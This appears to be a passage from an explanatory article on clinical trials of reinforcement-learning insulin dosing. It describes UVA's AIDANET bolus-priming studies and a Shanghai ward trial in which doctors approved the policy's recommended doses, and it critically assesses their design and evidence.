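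### A learned meal dose inside an existing controller

Insulin researchers have been more cautious about how much control they give reinforcement learning. In 2025 the University of Virginia began a trial (NCT06728059) in which it performs one task within a larger system. Boris Kovatchev, who helped develop the UVA/Padova simulator, is one of the trial's leaders.

The larger system is AIDANET, a controller that runs on a phone, reads a glucose monitor and drives a pump, with no input from the wearer at meals. One component, the bolus priming system, gives an early dose when glucose starts to change as it does after eating. The ordinary version uses the last 30 minutes of data, while the version trained by reinforcement learning uses patterns in glucose and insulin over the last three days. AIDANET's existing algorithm still controls the rest of the insulin.

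The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, describes a planned trial in 16 adults with type 1 diabetes. Participants use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, spend three days at a hotel, and then use the version with the learned module at home for a week. At the hotel, each person uses both versions in random order, for 18 hours each. These sessions run from 6 p.m. to noon and so include dinner and breakfast, according to the registry details that Syfrah (2024) reproduces. The main outcome is time in range during the sessions, and participants know which version they are using.

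Staff supervise the hotel stay and monitor the home week remotely. Every participant needs a companion who knows how to respond to severe hypoglycaemia and lives with them or within about half an hour. The trial excludes anyone who, in the past year, has had ketoacidosis, or a seizure or loss of consciousness from low glucose. These rules are sensible for a first test, but they leave out the people for whom a dosing error would be most dangerous.

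UVA (2025) reports that a computer simulation by Ali Tavasoli, who also helped tune the module, helped secure the FDA's permission for the trial. The agency has accepted simulation in this role since 2008.

The hotel sessions can detect only a large benefit. Suppose the difference between a person's two sessions has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is plausible when each session contains two meals. With 16 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference then extends about 8 points either way. Most of the reported improvements of learned policies over PID in simulation are smaller than that.

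The home week has no such direct comparison but, unlike the hotel stay, it should show whether the module still works when people get up late or skip meals. A module that searches three days of data for patterns may come to rely on breakfast being at eight, much as Zhao and colleagues' policy apparently learned its virtual patients' mealtimes.

The organisers planned to finish in July 2025, but no results appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The closest results in people come from a different version of AIDANET, in which a very small neural network imitates the original algorithm's doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a pilot in which six adults used that version for a week. Without meal announcements, their glucose was in range 67.7 per cent of the time.

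A larger Virginia trial (NCT07517770) has no published results yet either. According to its registry entry, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, 50 adults are to spend four weeks on AIDANET with the learned module, two weeks on AIDANET without it and two weeks on a hybrid system. The trial is planned to run from April 2026 to April 2027. Most of the 12 study visits take place by telephone or online, according to UVA Health's recruitment notice of the same title.

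If everyone completes the plan, the module will control mealtime priming for 1,400 person-days, compared with 112 in the first trial's home week. That is enough to notice a problem that occurs once in a few hundred days. The comparison with a hybrid system also matters because many people with type 1 diabetes already use one. A fully automatic controller that matched a hybrid system would spare them from counting carbohydrates, even if their glucose did not improve.

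Conventional automated insulin delivery has a much stronger record in people. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, another 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which these systems raised time in range by about 12 percentage points. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* still describes methods for learned mealtime dosing as "emerging research tools".

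### Recommendations on a hospital ward

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial (NCT05409391) that treated 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai for five days. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first 24 hours and the last. Time in range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below range hardly changed (1.2 to 1.3 per cent). Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

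Wang and colleagues trained their policy on a "patient model" instead of a physiological simulator. The model is a neural network, trained on the records of 12,981 hospital patients, that predicts a patient's glucose at seven points in the day. During this training, the policy also learned to imitate the doses doctors had given. Like Li and colleagues' surgical forest, the patient model is a learned simulator. Its predictions were rough, with an average error of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) on patients it had not trained on. The imitation probably did much to keep the policy's doses reasonable.

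Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared doses from the policy and from 15 doctors with an expert panel's doses for 40 past cases. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, junior doctors' by 1.46 and senior doctors' by 0.95. This comparison measures agreement with experts, which is a reasonable safety check but can't show that a patient would do better. The team also found that past patients whose doses had been close to the policy's recommendations had better glucose control. This is also weak evidence, because a policy that imitates doctors will mostly recommend common doses, and patients who need uncommon ones are often harder to treat.

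On the ward, the policy could only recommend doses. A doctor decided on every dose and accepted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. The injections were given at set times of day, so staff had time to consider each one. The Stanford policy, by contrast, changed its infusion every five seconds, too often for anyone to approve each dose.

The trial had no control group, so the policy's contribution to the 2.5 mmol/L fall in glucose cannot be separated from that of the hospital stay and the doctors. The patients were admitted because their glucose was too high, with an average HbA1c (a measure of glucose over the previous two to three months) of 8.8 per cent. On the ward they received regular meals and daily attention from specialists, which would probably lower glucose whoever chose the doses.
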